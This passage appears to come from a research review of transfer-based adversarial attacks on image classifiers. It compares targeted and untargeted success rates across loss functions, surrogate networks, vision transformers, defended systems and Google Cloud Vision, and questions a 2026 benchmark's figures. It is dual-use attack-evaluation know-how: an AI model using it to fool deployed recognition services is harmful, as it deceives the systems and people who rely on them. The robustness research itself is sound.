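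Inception-v3's design can't be much of an obstacle, because attacks with more varied inputs succeed against it. When Weng and colleagues rendered the image onto random 3D objects at each step, the logit attack from ResNet-50 reached a 67.4% success rate on Inception-v3, about the same as the 66.8% it reached on MobileNet-v2, a small convolutional network. Inception-v3 was still a poor surrogate, though, and the same attack built on it reached only 15.7% on VGG-16 and 17.4% on DenseNet-121.

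### Target classes that the network considers unlikely

The official target labels are of average difficulty. Zhao and colleagues also chose targets by their rank in the network's predictions for the original image, from second place to last. Weng and colleagues repeated this test for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 and added their rescaled losses. These are the targeted success rates in percent.

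| Loss | Test | 2nd | 10th | 200th | 500th | 800th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | original | 89.9 | 76.7 | 49.7 | 43.1 | 37.0 | 25.1 |
| Cross-entropy | repeat | 77.4 | 58.6 | 26.9 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 7.0 |
| Logit | original | 83.8 | 81.3 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 65.1 | 52.8 |
| Logit | repeat | 83.7 | 83.2 | 74.5 | 71.5 | 64.9 | 52.4 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | repeat | 91.3 | 88.7 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 58.8 |
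| Top-two gap | repeat | 87.4 | 81.7 | 61.3 | 51.6 | 43.1 | 23.0 |
| Angle | repeat | 92.4 | 89.1 | 80.3 | 79.2 | 76.1 | 66.3 |

Every loss succeeds less often as the target class becomes less likely, but the success rate falls far more with cross-entropy than with the logit loss. Even for the least likely class, the logit loss succeeds on more than half of the images. Untargeted attacks on this pair of models succeed almost every time. Targeted attacks with the logit loss fall short of that rate by about 16 percentage points for the second-ranked class and 47 for the last. With the angle loss, the gaps are about 7 and 34 points.

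The two cross-entropy rows differ by 12 to 23 points, while the logit rows differ by at most 2. The original cross-entropy row is probably more reliable. Both groups measured about 43% for cross-entropy on this pair in the ordinary test, and if the official targets are spread evenly over the ranks, results for the middle ranks should be close to that figure. For the 500th class, the original test gives 43.1% and the repeat gives 23.7%.

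The row for the top-two gap has the same problem. That loss reached 76.5% with the official targets but only 51.6% with the 500th-ranked class. The other losses in the repeat differed by at most 2 points between the two tests. Weng and colleagues concluded that the top-two gap does not work well for unlikely targets, but the drop may be due to something about this run.

### A commercial image-recognition service

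Zhao and colleagues also tested the attacks on Google Cloud Vision, a service whose network and training data are not public. They optimised the images against all four of their networks together for 300 steps, then submitted 100 whose originals the service had labelled correctly.

| Loss | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7% | 51% |
| Poincaré and triplet | 8% | 44% |
| Logit | 18% | 51% |

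Both columns report results for the same images, all of which were optimised towards a target class. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to the logit loss more than doubled targeted success but did not change the untargeted rate. Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar figures for the logit loss, 16% targeted and 51% untargeted.

The service returns up to ten labels, each with a confidence of at least 50%, and its labels do not match the ImageNet classes exactly. Zhao and colleagues counted a targeted success if the target, or a class close to it in meaning, appeared anywhere in the list, but an untargeted success only if the true class did not appear at all. Counting only the top label could lower the targeted rate and raise the untargeted one, so the gap of 33 points for the logit loss is probably an underestimate.

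### The 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues is the broadest comparison so far. They built the attacked images on ResNet-50 and tested them on twelve other networks:

- VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, which are convolutional.
- ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin, which are vision transformers. These cut the image into patches and use attention to relate the patches to each other. Visformer also relies heavily on convolutions.
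- Five defended systems. AT is a network trained on attacked images. HGD and NRP use trained networks to clean the image before classifying it. RS (randomised smoothing) classifies many noisy copies and takes a vote, and DiffPure adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model.

The next table compares two targeted attacks with untargeted attacks from the same benchmark. The closest untargeted counterpart to the logit loss is diverse inputs with momentum. Learn to Transform (L2T) searches for the best combination of image transformations at each step, and Wang and colleagues ran it both with and without a target. All figures are percentages.

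| Victim | Diverse inputs, untargeted | Logit loss, targeted | L2T, untargeted | L2T, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.0 | 22.8 | 95.1 | 80.5 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 66.2 | 16.7 | 94.2 | 88.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 57.1 | 19.4 | 90.7 | 79.4 |
| ViT | 27.5 | 2.4 | 63.2 | 41.5 |
| PiT | 39.7 | 5.5 | 80.6 | 75.3 |
| Visformer | 49.5 | 24.7 | 88.0 | 93.6 |
| Swin | 45.3 | 10.5 | 86.4 | 84.3 |
| HGD | 42.0 | 32.6 | 85.5 | 86.8 |
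| AT | 41.4 | 0.1 | 48.6 | 0.2 |
| RS | 28.8 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 0.0 |
| NRP | 58.3 | 0.0 | 80.2 | 2.7 |
| DiffPure | 19.9 | 0.1 | 42.1 | 2.9 |

Over the seven undefended victims, the logit loss has an average success rate of 14.6%, compared with 50.9% for its untargeted counterpart, a gap of about 36 points. L2T averages 77.6% with a target and 85.5% without one, a gap of about 8 points.

The comparison behind the 8-point gap favours the targeted attack, which ran for 300 steps while the untargeted one ran for only 10. On Visformer and HGD, the targeted rate is higher than the untargeted one, which would be impossible if both were measured on the same adversarial images. An untargeted L2T attack would probably also improve with more steps. But it can gain at most 14.5 points on average before reaching 100%, so the gap on these seven networks could not exceed about 22 points.

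### Good untargeted attacks can be poor targeted ones

Wang and colleagues ran several other image transformations in both forms. BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, DeCoWA warps it, and STM mixes it with a restyled copy. The averages below cover the seven undefended victim models.

| Transformation | Untargeted, 10 steps | Targeted, 300 steps | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| STM | 79.3% | 15.1% | 64 points |
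| DeCoWA | 81.8% | 25.9% | 56 points |
| BSR | 84.5% | 27.0% | 58 points |
| L2T | 85.5% | 77.6% | 8 points |

BSR and L2T are within a point of each other in the untargeted test but 51 points apart in the targeted one. All four attacks fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on at least 99.9% of images in the targeted test, so slow progress there can't explain the difference. The difference may arise because L2T combines several kinds of transformation and can change the combination from step to step, whereas the other three each apply only one kind.

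Adding surrogates does not make up for a weak attack either. For untargeted attacks, Wang and colleagues combined ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, and the basic ensemble attack averaged 54.4% success on the four transformers. The targeted version, apparently built on the same four networks, averaged 0.6%. It almost always succeeded on three of its surrogates, so results on the surrogates were again of little use in predicting the failure.

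Among attacks designed for targeted transfer, the Everywhere attack and Clean Feature Mixup do much better than the logit loss, while self-universality does worse. Wang and colleagues include ResNet-50 itself in their averages, which raises all of them. The averages in the last column exclude it.

| Targeted attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Printed average | Average over twelve victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
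| Self-universality | 6.2% | 0.9% | 10.8% | 3.4% |
| Logit loss | 22.8% | 2.4% | 14.8% | 11.2% |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 54.2% | 21.6% | 37.7% | 32.4% |
| Everywhere | 64.2% | 23.0% | 41.3% | 36.4% |
| L2T | 80.5% | 41.5% | 56.6% | 53.0% |

The benchmark's text does not always match its tables, which are the better guide. According to the text, the Everywhere attack performs best on nearly all networks, but in the table L2T equals or beats it on every one. The statement may refer only to attacks designed for targeted use, since L2T was developed for untargeted attacks and appears in the table for reference. The text also ranks feature-space fine-tuning and the Poincaré and triplet loss above the logit loss, but both have lower averages in the table.

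### Why are the logit results lower than in 2021?

The logit attack from ResNet-50 had a success rate of 62.7% on VGG-16 in 2021, but the 2026 figure is only 22.8%. Part of the drop is because the attack in the 2026 result fooled ResNet-50 itself on only 57.2% of images. Failures on ResNet-50 can't explain the whole drop, though. Even if every success on VGG-16 came from the images that fooled ResNet-50, at most 40% of those images transferred, which is still below 62.7%.

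Several other attacks appear in both the benchmark and earlier studies, which helps narrow down the causes. All were tested on the same collection of images with a perturbation limit of 16.

| Attack | Victim | Earlier result | 2026 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss, targeted | VGG-16 | 62.7% | 22.8% |
| Logit loss, targeted | Inception-v3 | 9.4% | 19.4% |
| Random 3D objects, targeted | VGG-16 | 76.8% | 21.3% |
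| Random 3D objects, targeted | Inception-v3 | 67.4% | 28.9% |
| Random 3D objects, targeted | MobileNet-v2 | 66.8% | 23.9% |
| Momentum only, untargeted, 10 steps | Inception-v3 | 53.2% | 37.4% |
| TTP generators, targeted | VGG-16 | 78.6% | 71.8% |

The attack with 3D objects lost 38 to 56 points, although it still fooled ResNet-50 on 98.8% of images. Untargeted transfer also fell, so something in the set-up must have made transfer from ResNet-50 harder in general, apart from whatever went wrong with the logit loss.

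The most likely cause is that the benchmark used a different ResNet-50, with the newer and more robust weights that Wang and colleagues recommend. The results for the TTP generators are indirect evidence of this. Weng and colleagues found that TTP fooled the ResNet-50 it had trained against on 97.0% of images, but in the benchmark it fools ResNet-50 on only 71.1%, slightly less often than it fools VGG-16. One would expect this if Wang and colleagues reused generators trained against the older weights, because the generators would not have been trained against the newer ResNet-50.

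Smaller images are a less convincing explanation. Wang and colleagues shrank them from 299 × 299 pixels to 224 × 224, but TTP lost only 7 points on VGG-16, and L2T reached 80.5% on that model with the smaller images. The step size differs little (1.6 instead of 2), and Zhao and colleagues found that much larger changes had little effect. Wang and colleagues also recommend saving attacked images in a standard format before testing them. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers changes each by at most half a unit, which is small compared with the perturbation limit of 16, although JPEG compression would remove more of the perturbation.

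Leaving out diverse inputs would lower success rates far more. The benchmark's default base attack for new objectives uses momentum alone, and Wang and colleagues give the detailed settings of each attack only in their published code. But the logit result of 19.4% on Inception-v3 suggests that this run did include some random transformation, because in Qin and colleagues' test even diverse inputs alone reached only 1.5% on that model after 400 steps. Self-universality looks more like an attack without enough variety, since it fooled ResNet-50 every time but Inception-v3 on only 2.8% of images.

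Two results remain unexplained. The logit loss did twice as well on Inception-v3 as it had in 2021, even though the 3D-object attack did much worse there. The logit loss also failed surprisingly often on the surrogate. It does nothing to stop other classes' logits from rising with the target's, which may matter more with the newer weights. But the 3D-object attack also used the logit loss in its original form, and it did not often fail on the surrogate in the benchmark. Running the full standard baseline from both sets of ResNet-50 weights, with everything else unchanged, would settle much of this.

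### Transformers

ViT is the hardest undefended victim for both targeted attacks in the main table and for the two untargeted attacks. But transformers as a group are not much harder than convolutional networks. The logit loss does slightly better on Visformer than on VGG-16, and L2T does better on both Visformer and Swin than on VGG-16.

Attacks from generators trained for a target class also transfer to transformers. M3D, which trains its generator against two networks and reduces the disagreement between them, reached success rates of 32.5% on ViT and 60.5% on Swin, compared with 8.0% and 30.5% for TTP. Both generators beat the logit loss on average in this benchmark, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found the logit attack roughly equal to TTP or better. The difference is hard to interpret because the logit run in this benchmark was weak.

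Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, report much lower targeted success. They attacked a standard ResNet-50 using 500 images that all the compared networks classified correctly, then tested the altered images on ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. At the usual limit, six of the seven attacks had average success rates between 0 and 1.6% with a target. The best, OPS, which applies random operations and small random perturbations, averaged 11.7%, compared with 71.9% without a target.

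The settings listed for the classifier tests give targeted attacks only 10 steps, so these figures may come from attacks that were stopped too soon, as in earlier work. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that the attacks had not simply failed to optimise, since many of them still fooled the surrogate. That is weak evidence of convergence, because earlier tests found that success on the surrogate peaks long before success on the victim. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also did not test L2T, the Everywhere attack or Clean Feature Mixup.

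They also argue that an untargeted perturbation at a limit of 16 may cause errors simply by degrading the image, without exploiting anything the networks share. If so, part of the gap would come from counting these errors as successful transfer. But their results suggest that degradation alone causes few errors at this limit, since a plain iterative attack caused errors on only 6.2% of images.

The objection rests partly on a plain attack built on an adversarially trained Swin, which fooled standard networks on 78.5% of images. But an adversarially trained surrogate may produce perturbations with features that other networks recognise, which would be genuine transfer. Random noise of the same size as the perturbations would be a better control.

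### Defended networks

Targeted attacks still have success rates close to zero on most defended systems. The exception among the benchmark's five defences is HGD, which offers little protection against these attacks. The logit loss succeeds more often on HGD than on any undefended model. On the other four defences, L2T's average success rate is 1.5% for targeted attacks and 52.6% for untargeted ones.

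Most of that difference on the adversarially trained network probably comes from images it misclassifies without any attack, because very weak untargeted attacks score nearly as well there as strong ones. Plain sign steps reach 39.7%, compared with only 7.5% on ViT, and L2T reaches 48.6%. If the network's error rate without an attack is almost 40%, as seems probable, L2T adds only about 9 points. For randomised smoothing, plain sign steps reach 26.2% and L2T reaches 39.6%. DiffPure is different, since L2T raises its error rate to 42.1%, from 8.7% with plain sign steps, while targeted success stays at 2.9%.

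In the benchmark, OPS seems to be an exception to the general failure of targeted attacks against defences. Its listed targeted success rates are 45.2% on the adversarially trained network, 36.3% on randomised smoothing and 39.1% on DiffPure, where no other targeted attack exceeds 3%. On the undefended networks, OPS is unremarkable, with 19.7% on VGG-16 and 13.0% on ViT. The figures for the defences look like misclassification rates entered in the wrong table, and the printed OPS average of 37.7% depends heavily on them.

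Earlier results were also near zero. Weng and colleagues also tested the 3D-object attack on two adversarially trained Inception networks, and no combination of loss and surrogate exceeded 1.7% success on either. Replacing the logit loss with rescaled cross-entropy made no useful difference on these networks, even when it raised success on ordinary networks by several points.

### Smaller perturbations

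The usual perturbation limit of 16 is generous, and lowering it reduces the success of both targeted and untargeted attacks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that at a limit of 4, OPS had an average success rate of 14.3% without a target and 0.3% with one, and the other six attacks never produced the target class on another network. These attacks may have run for only 10 steps, which would also affect the results. With a limit of 8 and 300 steps, Zhao and colleagues' logit attack still reached 44.5% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, down from 75.9% at a limit of 16.

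With small perturbations, the gap can also close because the untargeted attack fails. At a perturbation limit of 4, untargeted attacks built on a standard ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on at most 2.2% of the images it had originally classified correctly, so targeted success could be at most 2.2 percentage points lower.
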